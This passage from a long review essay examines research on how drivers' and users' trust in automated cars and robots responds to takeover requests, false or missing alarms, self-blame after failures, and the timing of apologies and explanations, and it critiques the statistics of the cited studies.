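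In these studies, people were driving the car themselves and could compare the alarm with what they saw on the road. The driver of a Level 3 car may be watching a film and unable to make that comparison. That driver depends on the lead time, which is the interval between the takeover request and the moment when the driver must be in control. Mishler cites research in which two seconds was too short for drivers to resume control but five seconds should have been enough.

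A longer lead time seems to help trust as well as safety. *From Overtrust to Distrust*, a 2025 simulator study, reports that Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *Effect of Takeover Request Time and Warning Modality on Trust* that earlier requests increased trust without confusing drivers. Signals that reached three senses had no clear advantage over signals that reached two.

*From Overtrust to Distrust* (2025) examined how 26 drivers responded to four takeover requests, prompted by a broken-down vehicle, roadworks, a motorway exit and a pedestrian. Each time, an icon appeared and a voice announced that automated driving was switching off. By the third request, trust had risen by 1.37 points on a seven-point scale among drivers whose trust was low to begin with, and by 0.69 among the rest. Reaction times did not change significantly, although a slowdown of nearly half a second between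 the first request and the last cannot be ruled out.

Trust rose after takeover requests in the 2025 study but fell after one in Mishler's. The announcement was clearer in the 2025 study, and drivers had been told to expect to take over. Drivers may come to see requests that always arrive when needed as a sign of a dependable car, but see a single request after three drives without one as a lapse. However, nobody in the 2025 study drove without takeover requests, so trust might have risen only because people were getting used to the car. The paper describes the rise as calibration, but the car's reliability never varied, so the results can't show whether the higher trust was more accurate.

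The rise in trust may not last either. In simulator experiments by Qu, Zhou and colleagues (*Understanding trust calibration in automated driving*), trust increased over a short period of takeovers but had dropped four months later.

A car can give a long warning only of a limit it can foresee, such as a motorway exit. *When there is no rush to take over* tests a takeover request for these exits that begins with information, moves on to a warning and ends with a command. A car cannot stage its request this way when steering assistance is lost suddenly.

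### False alarms and missing alarms

After a false alarm, people have reason to doubt the next alarm and may start to ignore it. When an alarm fails to sound, they have reason to doubt that silence means all is well, so they may watch the road more closely or take over without being asked. A single rating of trust can't distinguish these changes in behaviour. Many researchers have expected false alarms to do more harm because people notice and remember them, but in a car a missing alarm can have far worse consequences.

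In *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* (Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2019), 19 students adjusted their trust rating with buttons on the steering wheel during 16 three-minute trials. Each trial contained four road hazards, such as a cyclist or a pedestrian. The alarm, which warned of these hazards rather than of automation failures, sounded for all four, for none, or for all four plus a false alarm early or late in the trial.

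On the five-point scale, average trust was 3.51 when every alarm worked and 3.18 when every alarm was missing, a significant difference. It was 3.29 with an early false alarm and 3.44 with a late one, and neither differed significantly from the trials in which every alarm worked.

Sheng and colleagues also counted how often trust rose or fell within ten seconds of an event.

| Event in the trial | Number of trials | Trust fell at least once | Trust rose at least once |
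|---|---|---|---|
| Four hazards, all alarms missing | 76 | 67% | 51% |
| Four hazards, all alarms working | 228 | 51% | 59% |
| One false alarm | 151 | 25% | 19% |

The first two rows add up to more than 100 per cent because they count whole trials, so a driver who lowered the rating after the cyclist and raised it after the pedestrian appears in both columns. In a trial with four missing alarms, trust has four chances to fall, compared with only one in the last row. The paper nevertheless calls these figures the probability of a change after an event, which makes missing alarms seem far more damaging than false ones.

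A rough correction is possible. If each of four hazards has the same independent chance *p* of being followed by a fall in trust, the share of trials with at least one fall is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁴.

If hazards are treated as independent, a share of 67 per cent corresponds to a chance of about 24 per cent for each missing alarm, almost the same as the 25 per cent for a false alarm. For a hazard with a working alarm, the chance is about 16 per cent. These numbers are approximate because hazards are unlikely to be fully independent. The software also set the rating to zero whenever a driver took manual control, which drivers could do in half of the trials, so some of the recorded falls in trust may have been takeovers.

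*Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared the two types of error in a car that offered advice. Thirty drivers each made 16 trips along a foggy simulated street. At the junction, a screen showed whether the car had detected an obstacle and suggested braking or going straight on. The driver had seven seconds to choose. The car's information was always correct for one group, 75 per cent of the time for another and 50 per cent for a third.

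Li and colleagues report that people trusted the car more in situations that could produce a false alarm (an average of 3.57 out of 5) than in those that could produce a miss (3.46). There is good reason to doubt this finding, because the same test statistic is also printed for a different comparison, which was not significant (p = 0.092). The paper is also inconsistent about whether the pedestrian was present in the false-alarm situations or in the miss situations.

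Most of the trials contained no error, and the averages include the group whose car never made one. The gap between the two situations was about 0.09 of a point in that group and about 0.07 in the group whose car was wrong half the time. If false alarms and misses affected trust differently, the gap should have been larger in the group with more errors. The gap may instead come from the situations themselves, since one involved a pedestrian and the other an empty junction.

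The experiment is more informative about reliability. Average trust fell from 4.05 with the perfect system to 3.40 and 3.09 with the two less reliable ones. Drivers followed 100, 76 and 52 per cent of the suggestions, close to the share that were correct. They made the correct choice in 98 per cent of trials, so they must have been checking the junction for themselves. Drivers with the perfect system rated their awareness of the situation lowest, and one said she had virtually stopped watching the road by the last few trips. Reliable advice can thus produce the same dependence that Abe and Richardson found with early alarms.

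### What drivers can learn from an alarm

There is strong evidence that alarms help people respond to an emergency, but much less that they teach people where a system is likely to fail. To learn that, a driver has to connect the alarm with its cause. The drivers in Mishler's study could see the construction site and might have guessed that the car could not handle it. When a car's camera loses the lane markings, the driver may see nothing unusual, and three beeps would not identify the cause.

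Neither Mishler nor Correa-Jullian and colleagues tested whether drivers could predict where the car would next need help. Correa-Jullian and colleagues asked people whether they could understand the system, but people can be wrong about this. In the study by Manchon and colleagues, drivers found plausible explanations for alerts that had no cause. A better test would be to show drivers several new roads after an alarm and ask where they would leave the automation on. If they had learned something about the system from the alarm, they should choose better than drivers who experienced the same failure without one.

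An alarm may be more useful to drivers who already know why the car might stop. In *The more you know*, drivers who had learned this beforehand could match the event to an explanation they already had, so the alarm did not need to include one.

Learning becomes harder still when many alarms sound at once. In the first few minutes of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979, more than 100 alarms went off, and no system suppressed the unimportant ones. Before the explosion at the Milford Haven oil refinery in Wales in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in about 11 minutes. These accidents show how a flood of alarms can hide the cause of a failure, because one fault sets off alarms in many parts of a plant and the operators cannot easily tell which came first. They don't show how such a flood changes trust, because they provide no measurements of it.

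A car has far fewer alarms, but a similar problem could arise. If a blocked camera disables lane centring, emergency braking and speed sign recognition, the driver may receive three messages about one fault. The driver could lose too much trust in the car by taking them for three separate faults, or too little by dismissing them all as a glitch.

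## What happens when people question themselves straight after a failure?

When a car drifts over the lane line without an alarm, its driver has no recorded data to read and nobody to ask in the first few minutes, and so has to work out the cause alone. The driver may decide that their own hand switched off the lane centring, that the system failed, or that a sharp bend or worn markings caused the drift. Experiments outside driving suggest that this judgement affects trust and that people can easily get it wrong. Asking them to stop and think doesn't reliably help.

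### Three explanations for one drift

If the system failed, the driver should trust it less. If the driver's hand switched the steering off, the steering is as reliable as before, though the driver has learned how easily this can happen. If the road caused the failure, the driver should trust the system less on similar roads and just as much elsewhere, which would improve the resolution of that trust.

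People who ask who was to blame can overlook the system's failure. If the steering assistance in a Level 2 car drops out while the driver is looking at a phone, the driver is at fault, but the system has also failed. A driver who concludes only "I should have been watching" may go on trusting a faulty system as much as before.

Other people tend to judge in the same way. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues report in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* that observers blame a person more for an AI's mistake if that person could have taken control. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites research in which people held the occupants of fully automated vehicles responsible for crashes, partly because they expected the occupants to foresee the harm. Drivers may judge themselves differently from how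 outsiders judge them.

### Trust against self-confidence

What the driver does next depends on self-confidence as well as trust in the car. Lee and Moray reported in 1994 that people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the job by hand, and take over when their self-confidence is higher. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) had already studied how the two attitudes relate to the use of automation in a simulated pasteurization plant. A model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's personal bias explained 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variation in operators' use of three automatic controllers. The personal biases, which matched operators' general attitudes to automation, account for an unknown part of that figure.

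If people use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, the same failure can raise or lower their reliance on it, depending on what they blame. Suppose a driver rates their trust in lane centring at 70 out of 100 and their confidence in their own steering at 60, and so uses the system. The car then drifts. If the driver blames the system and their trust drops 15 points to 55, it is now below their self-confidence, so they would steer for themselves. If they blame their own steering, their confidence drops to 45 instead, and they have more reason to keep using the system.

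| Driver's explanation | Trust in the system | Confidence in own steering | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system failed | 55 | 60 | Steer by hand |
| I made a mistake | 70 | 45 | Use the system, with less hesitation than before |
| The road was to blame | 70, but lower on similar bends | 60, but perhaps lower on similar bends | Use the system on ordinary roads |

A driver who wrongly takes the blame would therefore rely on the system more after it has failed.

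The example assumes that self-blame lowers the driver's confidence in steering. Someone who knocked the wheel by accident may still think they steer well, but doubt their ability to supervise the car. They might switch the system off or, more dangerously, take their hand off the wheel to avoid another override. *The Interplay Between Driver Dynamic Trust and Their Self-Confidence in Monitoring Automation*, a 2025 driving study, examines confidence in monitoring specifically.

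People who misjudge their own ability can rely on automation inappropriately even when their trust in it is accurate. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju of 249 people, in which those who overestimated their competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. It also reports that Ma and colleagues found more rational reliance among people with better-calibrated self-confidence.

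### Whom do people blame?

Psychologists have long observed a self-serving bias, in which people take credit for success and blame failure on others or on circumstances. A driver with this bias would blame the car. But some experiments with robots have found the reverse.

Chang, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Responsibility for Performance Failure on Worker-Robot Trust in Construction Collaborative Tasks*, created a failure much like the ambiguous drift. Thirty-five engineering students laid heavy blocks with a lifting robot in virtual reality. The robot would not put down a block correctly if the student had forgotten the mortar or moved the robot to the wrong place. In one session it also malfunctioned and did not drop blocks as expected, so students could suspect either the robot or themselves.

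All 35 students noticed the problem, and 19 of them blamed themselves, although the robot was at fault. Average trust in the robot did not change among those 19. Among the 16 who blamed the robot, trust fell by 0.31 of a point on a five-point scale.

The difference in trust is less certain than the number who blamed themselves. It just reached significance (p = 0.046) in a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give a value of about 0.09. The students also chose their own explanations, and those inclined to trust the robot may have been more willing to blame themselves, so trust may have led to self-blame as much as self-blame led to trust.

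Other machines failed in the same session. A drone struck the student, another struck a fellow worker, and a screen gave wrong information about approaching drones. Of the students who blamed themselves for the block, eight had lost trust in both the drones and the screen. Their trust in the lifting robot fell by 0.25 of a point, while trust in it rose by 0.18 among the other 11. Muir and Moray had found no such spread of distrust between separate components of their process plant. If it occurs in cars, drivers who blame themselves for a drift might still lose trust in the lane centring because the parking sensors have been malfunctioning.

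People may be especially likely to blame themselves when they can see no other cause. In *Blaming yourself, your partner, or an unexpected event*, 55 participants each carried a weighted box along a path with a human partner. After a poor result, participants tended to blame themselves unless they had experienced a surprising event, in which case they blamed themselves, their partner and the event about equally. A driver whose car drifts on an ordinary-looking road might also blame themselves, although people may treat a car differently from a human partner.

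### When people find out at once who was right

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) tested whether an automation error reduces trust more when the person's own first answer was right. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures and then did 40 memory trials. In each trial they saw two pictures and chose the one they remembered. A decision aid then recommended one of the two, and the participants made a final choice. They learned at once whether that choice was correct, and then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group.

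Wrong advice always lowered trust, but by different amounts.

| First answer | Response to the wrong advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Switched to the aid's choice | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Right | Kept their own choice | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Aid agreed with them | Wrong | −4.2 |

When the final answer was wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points if the person's first answer had been right and by 4.2 if it had been wrong, though the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.07). The two situations also differ in whether the aid changed the person's answer. With only two pictures to choose from, the aid's wrong advice matched a wrong first answer, but it led people whose first answer was right to switch to the wrong picture.

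People who kept their own correct answer lost only 3.7 points, less than people who had been wrong from the start. So being right at first does not seem to make people harsher by itself, and they may instead resent being misled. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap between 5.0 and 3.7 (p = 0.01) to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. But the final answer was wrong only when people had followed the bad advice, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a bad outcome from the effect of being misled.

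Cases where the advice was correct give better evidence that people's own performance affects their trust. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it helped someone fix a wrong first answer, compared with 1.2 when their first answer was already right (p < 0.001). Yang and colleagues regard such differences as irrational, but the larger increase could also be sensible, because an aid that succeeds where a person fails has shown it can handle a difficult case.

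These participants could always work out whether the aid had been right, but the driver cannot in the first minutes after a drift. The study therefore describes how people revise their trust once they know whether the aid was right, not how they decide when they are unsure.

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, compared immediate feedback with none. They asked 80 students to find faulty products on a simulated production line using red and green cues. The cues were right 90 per cent of the time for half of the students, which made them more accurate than the students themselves, and 70 per cent of the time for the rest, which made them less accurate. After each of 200 decisions, half of each group saw a message indicating whether they had been right. Everyone had received such messages in training.

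Feedback made students follow the cues more but did not affect their trust ratings, although the paper's abstract reports that trust increased. With the better aid, trust averaged 3.4 out of 5 with feedback and 3.3 without it. Students' confidence in their decisions rose from 3.2 to 4.0, but they made those decisions with the aid, so the rise doesn't show that they thought more highly of their own ability.

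The extra reliance helped only with the better aid. Students working alone scored 1.79 on a standard measure of how well someone distinguishes faulty products from sound ones. With the better aid, they scored 2.0 without feedback and 2.48 with feedback, close to the 2.6 the aid would have achieved alone. With the poorer aid, they scored about 1.6 with or without feedback, which was worse than working unaided.

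The results also count against Lee and Moray's rule. Students trusted the poorer aid much less than they trusted themselves, but they still sometimes followed it. Their initial self-confidence did not predict how much they used either aid. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest people see themselves as part of a team with the aid and feel that both should contribute. A driver might similarly keep using lane centring after losing trust in it, because the car provides it.

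Feedback may matter more when a system's reliability changes. Dalhousie University's *most people dont trust automation* describes an experiment in which people received no direct feedback on performance, and their trust kept falling over 300 trials even after the automation had become completely reliable. The researchers suggest that people who had learned to ignore the automation stopped checking it and so missed the improvement. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) examines how feedback affects trust and self-confidence while reliability changes.

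### Prompts to stop and think

A car could prompt drivers to question themselves by asking what happened, or by making them wait before switching the system on again. Researchers have tried similar measures with AI advice and robots, but at different moments and for different purposes.

The most encouraging result comes from *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), in which people answered 30 science questions with an AI assistant. After each question, participants saw the correct answer and rated their trust out of 10. If the rating was above 8, the experimenters made them wait ten seconds after seeing the next piece of advice and asked them to consider it carefully. This made them accept wrong advice less often and improved the accuracy of their final answers. When trust was below 5, a ten-second message claiming that the AI was thinking brought no such benefit.

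High trust triggered this pause, whether or not the AI had just made a mistake. The pause directed attention to the next answer rather than to the cause of the last error. A car could impose a similar wait when the driver next switches on lane centring, but it would need a measure of how much the driver trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from people's earlier interactions, and none had a correlation above about 0.5 with the trust ratings people reported.

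In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) gave 30 participants a short pause for reflection after a four-legged robot failed to deliver a brick or to count bricks correctly, then apologised. Participants rated their trust before and after the pause. Average trust fell from 65.6 to 65.2 out of 100 in the delivery task and from 61.8 to 61.0 in the counting task. The researchers do not give the wording of what participants were to reflect on, and the study had no group without a pause.

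This is weak evidence against reflection. The robot had already apologised, so participants had little reason to wonder who had caused the failure. The averages may also hide differences between people. Trust slipped back during the pause among the 18- to 24-year-olds and stayed almost flat among the over-30s, but these groups had only 12 and 10 participants.

In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants managed uncrewed vehicles by agreeing or disagreeing with automated advice. When their trust was inappropriate, a message told them to take their time and check the display carefully. The message did not improve how accurately they used the automation, whereas a more transparent display improved accuracy and shortened decision times.

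Examining a system's errors can even make people too suspicious of it. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), researchers asked people to debug an AI system, hoping that knowing its weaknesses would help them rely on it more appropriately. Participants relied on it less, and generally underestimated its performance and believed they could do better themselves. The researchers suspect that the exercise gave a bad first impression of the system. A driver who spends the first week of ownership analysing one drift might similarly underestimate the car's automation.

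No known study has tested what happens when people are prompted to question themselves after a failure in automated driving. These four experiments also don't show how well people can judge whether they or the system caused a failure, because none was designed to test that.

### Is it better to ask straight away?

The best argument for asking at once is that the driver still remembers what happened, and may not in two weeks. Some of the evidence exists only in that memory, since a recorder may show that the wheel turned but not whether the driver meant to turn it. The driver is also likely to care about the answer just after a fright, and will probably decide whether to use the system again before any expert report arrives.

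The main objection is that the driver lacks the data to identify the cause. Thinking for longer doesn't supply that data and may only produce a more convincing story, like the ones drivers told about false alerts in the study by Manchon and colleagues.

Other people may never question what happened. In research on people working with industrial robots, Legler, Langer and colleagues (2025) found that a control group tended to overtrust the robot and disregard its failures. A prompt could help such people by drawing their attention to the failure, even if they couldn't explain it.

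Settling on an explanation too soon can lead a driver to misjudge the system's reliability by more. In the earlier example of 19 clean drives and one drift, a driver who is certain of the wrong explanation is off by 0.043, while one who considers the two explanations equally likely estimates the reliability at 0.931 and is off by about 0.022 whichever is true.

A remembered detail should usually change the driver's estimate of the system's reliability only slightly. Suppose the driver remembers feeling the wheel resist, and that this feeling is twice as common after an accidental override as after a system failure. The probability of an override then rises from 1/2 to 2/3, but the estimated reliability rises only from 0.931 to 0.938.

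The prompt "was it you or the car?" pushes the driver towards more certainty than the evidence supports. It might be safer to ask what the driver noticed, such as whether the wheel resisted or the lane-centring symbol had gone out, and to offer "don't know" as an answer. The driver could then stay cautious without settling on a cause, and investigators would have a fresh account to compare with the recorded data.

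## Does an apology or explanation work better at once or just before the next decision?

When a driver can't tell what caused a drift, the car might help by apologising, promising to do better or explaining the fault. It could do this as soon as it is back in its lane or when the driver next reaches for the lane-centring button. Researchers call this trust repair. The main experiments on its timing used a robot guide in a virtual building. Messages worked when the robot next asked people to follow it, but mostly failed straight after its mistake. They gave people no evidence that the robot had improved, so a successful repair could leave people trusting it more than they should.

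### A robot that takes a detour

In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) recruited 480 people online and analysed the results of 319. Participants followed a simulated robot through an office building to a meeting room. The robot led one group straight there and took everyone else on a detour through another room. A fire alarm was then announced on screen, and participants had 30 seconds to escape. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while an ordinary exit sign pointed to a different exit about as far away.

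Robinette and colleagues measured trust by whether people followed the robot, which is strictly a measure of reliance. In the emergency, 71 per cent followed it after good guidance, compared with 24 per cent after a detour and no message.

The other groups went on the detour and then saw a speech bubble above the robot. Some saw it in the meeting room straight after the mistake, when the robot either apologised for taking so long or promised to be a better guide "next time". Others saw it during the emergency, as they chose an exit. The late apology was worded almost the same as the early one, but "next time" in the promise became "this time". Two more groups saw either an empty bubble or the words "This exit is closer" during the emergency.

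| Content of the bubble | Early message against no message | Late message against no message | Early against late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | p = 0.144 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.003 |
| Apology | p = 0.086 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.089 |
| "This exit is closer" | not tested | p < 0.001 | not tested |
| Nothing | not tested | p = 0.110 | not tested |

All three messages given just before the next decision persuaded significantly more people to follow the robot, but neither message given right after the mistake did. Robinette and colleagues conclude that a robot should wait until the next decision to address its mistake.

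The evidence that timing matters is stronger for promises than for apologies, but the early and late promises differed in more than their timing. Robinette and colleagues suggest that people may discount a promise about a "next time" that might never come. The apology is the fairer test because its wording hardly changed, and the difference between early and late apologies was not significant.

Early messages may also have helped. The analysis included only 25 people who had seen the early promise and 34 who had seen the early apology, too few to detect a modest benefit. *When Should a Robot Apologize?* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2018) reports that in the group's earlier work, 40 per cent of people followed the robot after an early apology or promise and 79 per cent after a late one. Both figures are well above the 24 per cent who followed it without any message.

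### Why would a late message work better?

Nayyar and Wagner ran the evacuation again with 558 people to find out why timing mattered. They varied how long the late message stayed on the screen, how many questions people answered before the alarm, and whether there was an emergency. The table shows how many people followed the robot after a detour.

| Version of the experiment | Early message | Late message |
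|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.6% | 69.7% |
| Message visible for 5 seconds | not tested | 67.7% |
| Message visible for 3 seconds | not tested | 53.3% |
| Shorter survey before the alarm | 33.3% | 58.3% |
| No emergency | 41.7% | 50.0% |

The standard version confirmed the advantage of the late message (p < 0.001). That message normally stayed above the robot for as long as the robot was in view, but a five-second message did almost as well, so the long display doesn't explain the result. Fewer people followed the robot when the message lasted only three seconds. Nayyar and Wagner infer that people have to take in a message before it can work. This is plausible, but a rough calculation from their figures gives p = 0.18 for the drop from 69.7 to 53.3 per cent, so the drop could be due to chance.

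Forgetting is another possible explanation. Before the alarm, people answered questions about the robot's guidance and explained their answers. Shortening this survey to a single yes-or-no question made the alarm come sooner. More people then followed the robot after an early message, which is consistent with their having forgotten the apology during the longer survey. Fewer followed it after a late message, which is consistent with their having forgotten the mistake. But neither change was statistically significant (p = 0.322 and 0.326), so this explanation remains unproven.

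The long survey's questions may also have weakened the early apology, even if nobody forgot it. Someone who has just read an apology and then has to write down what they thought of the robot's guidance will think about the detour again.

The evidence better supports the emergency as an explanation for the late message's advantage. Without a fire alarm or a visible countdown, that advantage shrank from 47 percentage points to 8 and was no longer significant (p = 0.444). A rough calculation suggests that this drop is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). Nayyar and Wagner point out that people under time pressure attend to fewer cues, so a message above the robot may have had an unusually strong influence. When nothing was at stake, participants seemed to choose almost at random.

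This makes it risky to apply the results to cars. A driver deciding whether to switch on lane centring has no countdown. The evacuation is more like a takeover request, where the driver has seconds to decide whether to follow the car's instruction.

Exclusions may also have biased the comparison. Nayyar and Wagner excluded 234 of their 558 participants who could not identify the robot's message afterwards, and Robinette and colleagues excluded 29 per cent of their valid sample for the same reason. People in the meeting room were standing in front of the robot when it apologised, but someone who ran straight for the exit sign in the emergency could have missed the message and been excluded. The people who remained in the emergency group had at least looked at the robot, and may already have been more inclined to follow it.

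Excluding people from the analysis could have inflated the benefit of late messages considerably. In the standard late group, 23 of the 33 people analysed followed the robot. Nayyar and Wagner had recruited about 60 for each group, so if none of the other 27 followed it, the true figure would be 38 per cent rather than 70. That is the most extreme case, but neither paper reports what the excluded people did.

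### Long after the failure, or close to the decision?

In these experiments, the "late" message came just as people had to choose an exit. Only a short survey and a paragraph about the fire separated that moment from the failure, and Robinette and colleagues call the time between them insignificant.

Delaying the message also brought it closer to the next decision, as with the Friday and Monday explanations described earlier. The results therefore can't show whether the longer wait or the closeness to the decision mattered.

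An experimenter could separate them by varying the decision as well as the message. For example, lane centring could fail on Friday evening for three groups of drivers.

| Group | Explanation | Next decision | Time since failure | Time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Friday | Friday | Short | Short |
| B | Friday | Monday | Short | Long |
| C | Monday | Monday | Long | Short |

If a message works because it comes close to the decision, groups A and C should respond alike and group B should respond less. If drivers need time to calm down before they will listen, only group C should respond well. No known experiment has made this comparison.

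Many real drivers would be in group A. A driver whose car drifts on a motorway can turn the system back on within a minute, so an immediate message also comes just before the next decision. The advice to wait matters only for drivers who leave the system off for a while.

### Repair that wears off

Pak and Rovira (2023), in *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*, explain the evacuation results differently. They treat trust repair as persuasion and apply Petty and Cacioppo's (1986) elaboration likelihood model, a theory of attitude change in which a message can persuade people in two ways. On the central route, people think carefully about the message's content. This requires a message with real information about the error and a listener with the motivation and mental capacity to consider it. On the peripheral route, people respond to something simpler, such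 as an expression of regret, without examining it.

Trust that people regain by the central route should last and survive further failures, while trust regained by the peripheral route should fade quickly and fall more at the next failure. Repetition should make a detailed explanation more persuasive but an apology less so, as people notice how little the apology contains.

Under this model, early apologies in the evacuation may have worked at first and then worn off. Robinette and colleagues measured people's choices only at the end, when the early apologies were older than the late ones. The late apologies might have worn off just as fast, but no one checked afterwards. Pak and Rovira also predict that delaying a repair encourages the peripheral route, as distraction and time pressure do. An apology delayed until Monday morning might then persuade the driver to press the button that day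 but have little effect on trust by Wednesday.

This is a useful warning about when to measure trust, but the evidence for the two routes is thin. Pak and Rovira class "This exit is closer" as an informative explanation that worked by the central route. But it didn't explain the detour, and people accepted it without checking, which sounds more like the peripheral route. They also discuss a study by Kohn and others that tested ten responses to faults in videos of self-driving cars. By their account, only a simple apology after a delay raised trust. They suggest that an explanation didn't raise trust because it may have lacked detail. Since the model can so easily accommodate results after the fact, it needs to be tested on predictions made in advance.

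The study by Naderi and colleagues casts doubt on the idea that an apology's effect fades very quickly. The robot apologised straight after failing. Average trust rose by about eight points out of 100 after the apology, then hardly fell during the pause for reflection. If the effect can last through that pause, it is not obvious why it should wear off during a short survey. However, the study had no group without an apology, so some of the rise may have been ordinary recovery. Trust ratings in a calm setting may also last better than a willingness to follow a robot out of a fire.

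Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) tried to compare messages more directly in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*. In each of 60 trials, participants chose whether to let a simulated hospital robot deliver medicine on its own or steer it themselves. The robot failed a quarter of the time and then gave one of four messages. The researchers fitted a model in which each person's trust is either high or low at any moment, and estimated how often it changed.

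| Event | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Failure, then short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Failure, then long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Failure, then apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Failure, then denial of a mistake | 0.88 | 0 |

The long explanation, which described both the cause and the remedy, restored low trust best, as Pak and Rovira's model would predict. But the short explanation, which also gave a cause, restored none. A single successful delivery raised trust twice as much as the best message. These estimates come from only 16 people. The robot also gave a message straight after every failure, so we can't tell how much any message improved on silence or whether its timing mattered.

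### Messages during or straight after the failure

Other recent experiments suggest that an immediate message can work, though the benefit may take time to appear. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot refused for 30 seconds to help with a fire because it was helping someone leave the building. Half the players saw only the message "I'm busy", and the others saw the reason.

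The explanation made little difference to the initial drop in trust after the robot's refusal. Trust fell from about 8 out of 10 to 4.7 with the explanation and 4.3 without it. By the end of the game, after the robot had gone back to helping, trust averaged 7.9 among players who knew the reason and 6.2 among the rest (p = 0.026). Measuring trust only right after the refusal would have missed this later difference. An explanation at the moment of failure may therefore affect how people interpret the robot's later behaviour, even if it doesn't change their first reaction.

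Results from a longer questionnaire were less encouraging. Scores fell over the session by 5.8 points out of 100 in the explanation group and by 6.4 in the other group. These falls are almost the same size, although Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the larger one was statistically significant.

Their experiment varied the content of the message but not its timing. They cite the evacuation studies to support explaining during the failure, but the messages that worked in those studies came during the emergency, after the failure was over.

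Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, tested how people respond when a robot acknowledges its failure within moments. Fifty-four people assembled puzzles with a robot arm that failed three times. After a failure, the robot carried on as if nothing had happened, said that something might have gone wrong, or named the error and corrected it where possible. People consistently rated the robot higher when it acknowledged the failure in either way. The vague admission helped even though it left the participant to fix the problem, so the correction can't explain the whole benefit.

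Some of this improvement in ratings was probably justified, because the acknowledgement, like an alarm, was evidence that the machine could detect its own failures. An apology in a speech bubble may not provide such evidence.

Immediate promises are risky if the fault comes back. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite research by Nesset and others in which a robot promised to improve and then failed again, and trust fell further than when the robot had not responded at all. A car that promises to stay in its lane before anyone knows why it drifted could easily break that promise. Messages also become less effective as failures accumulate. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that after three failures, no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored people's belief in a robot's ability or integrity.

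Trust repair appears to have a small effect overall. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of 22 studies, with 3,763 participants, that compared a repair with no repair. Apologies and explanations did best, but Esterwood calls the average effect too small to be "practically meaningful". None of the three main findings in the abstract concerns timing, although Esterwood and Robert (2022) had suggested in an earlier review that timing might explain why results differ.

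No known meta-analysis has compared early with late messages. If timing mattered everywhere as much as it did in the standard evacuation, averaging early and late messages together could hide a large effect. But the evacuation results come from one research group and one type of task, in an emergency, so timing may matter less in other settings.

### Explanations from a car

The closest test of timing in a car involved no failure. In *Look who's talking now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) gave 32 people four drives in a simulated Level 4 car, each with three surprising but sensible actions, such as a sudden change of route. On one drive the car explained each action seven seconds beforehand, and on another within a second afterwards. On a third it asked for permission, and on the other it gave no explanation.

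People trusted the car more when it explained its actions beforehand than when it explained them afterwards (p = 0.018) or not at all (p = 0.013). When the early and late explanations were combined, trust was no higher than with no explanation. Each drive had different events, so some of the difference in trust may come from the events themselves. For instance, the car gave advance notice of an oversized vehicle ahead, but explained its response to an abruptly stopped truck only after changing lanes.

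In this study, "before" means before the car acts, whereas "late" in the evacuation means just before the next decision, when the failure has already surprised people. Advance notice prevents surprise by telling people what the car is about to do, but it can't help with a sudden malfunction that the car can't detect in advance. The passengers in this study also had no decision to make, except on the drive where the car asked for permission, because Du and colleagues had told them not to take over.

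A study by Körber and others, which Du and colleagues describe, is closer to the case of a failure. In it, the car explained a takeover request after making it. Drivers felt that they understood the system better, though they may not have understood it correctly, and they did not trust it significantly more. There is no reason for an explanation of a real limit to raise drivers' trust, so this could be a good outcome.

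Explanations can also be wrong. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) showed 232 people short videos of an automated car that always drove correctly. Each person saw every situation three times, each time with an explanation of different accuracy. The accurate one might be that the car was braking for a pedestrian. The second had the correct action but a cyclist in place of the pedestrian, and the third also had the wrong action.

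| Rating out of 10 | Accurate explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |

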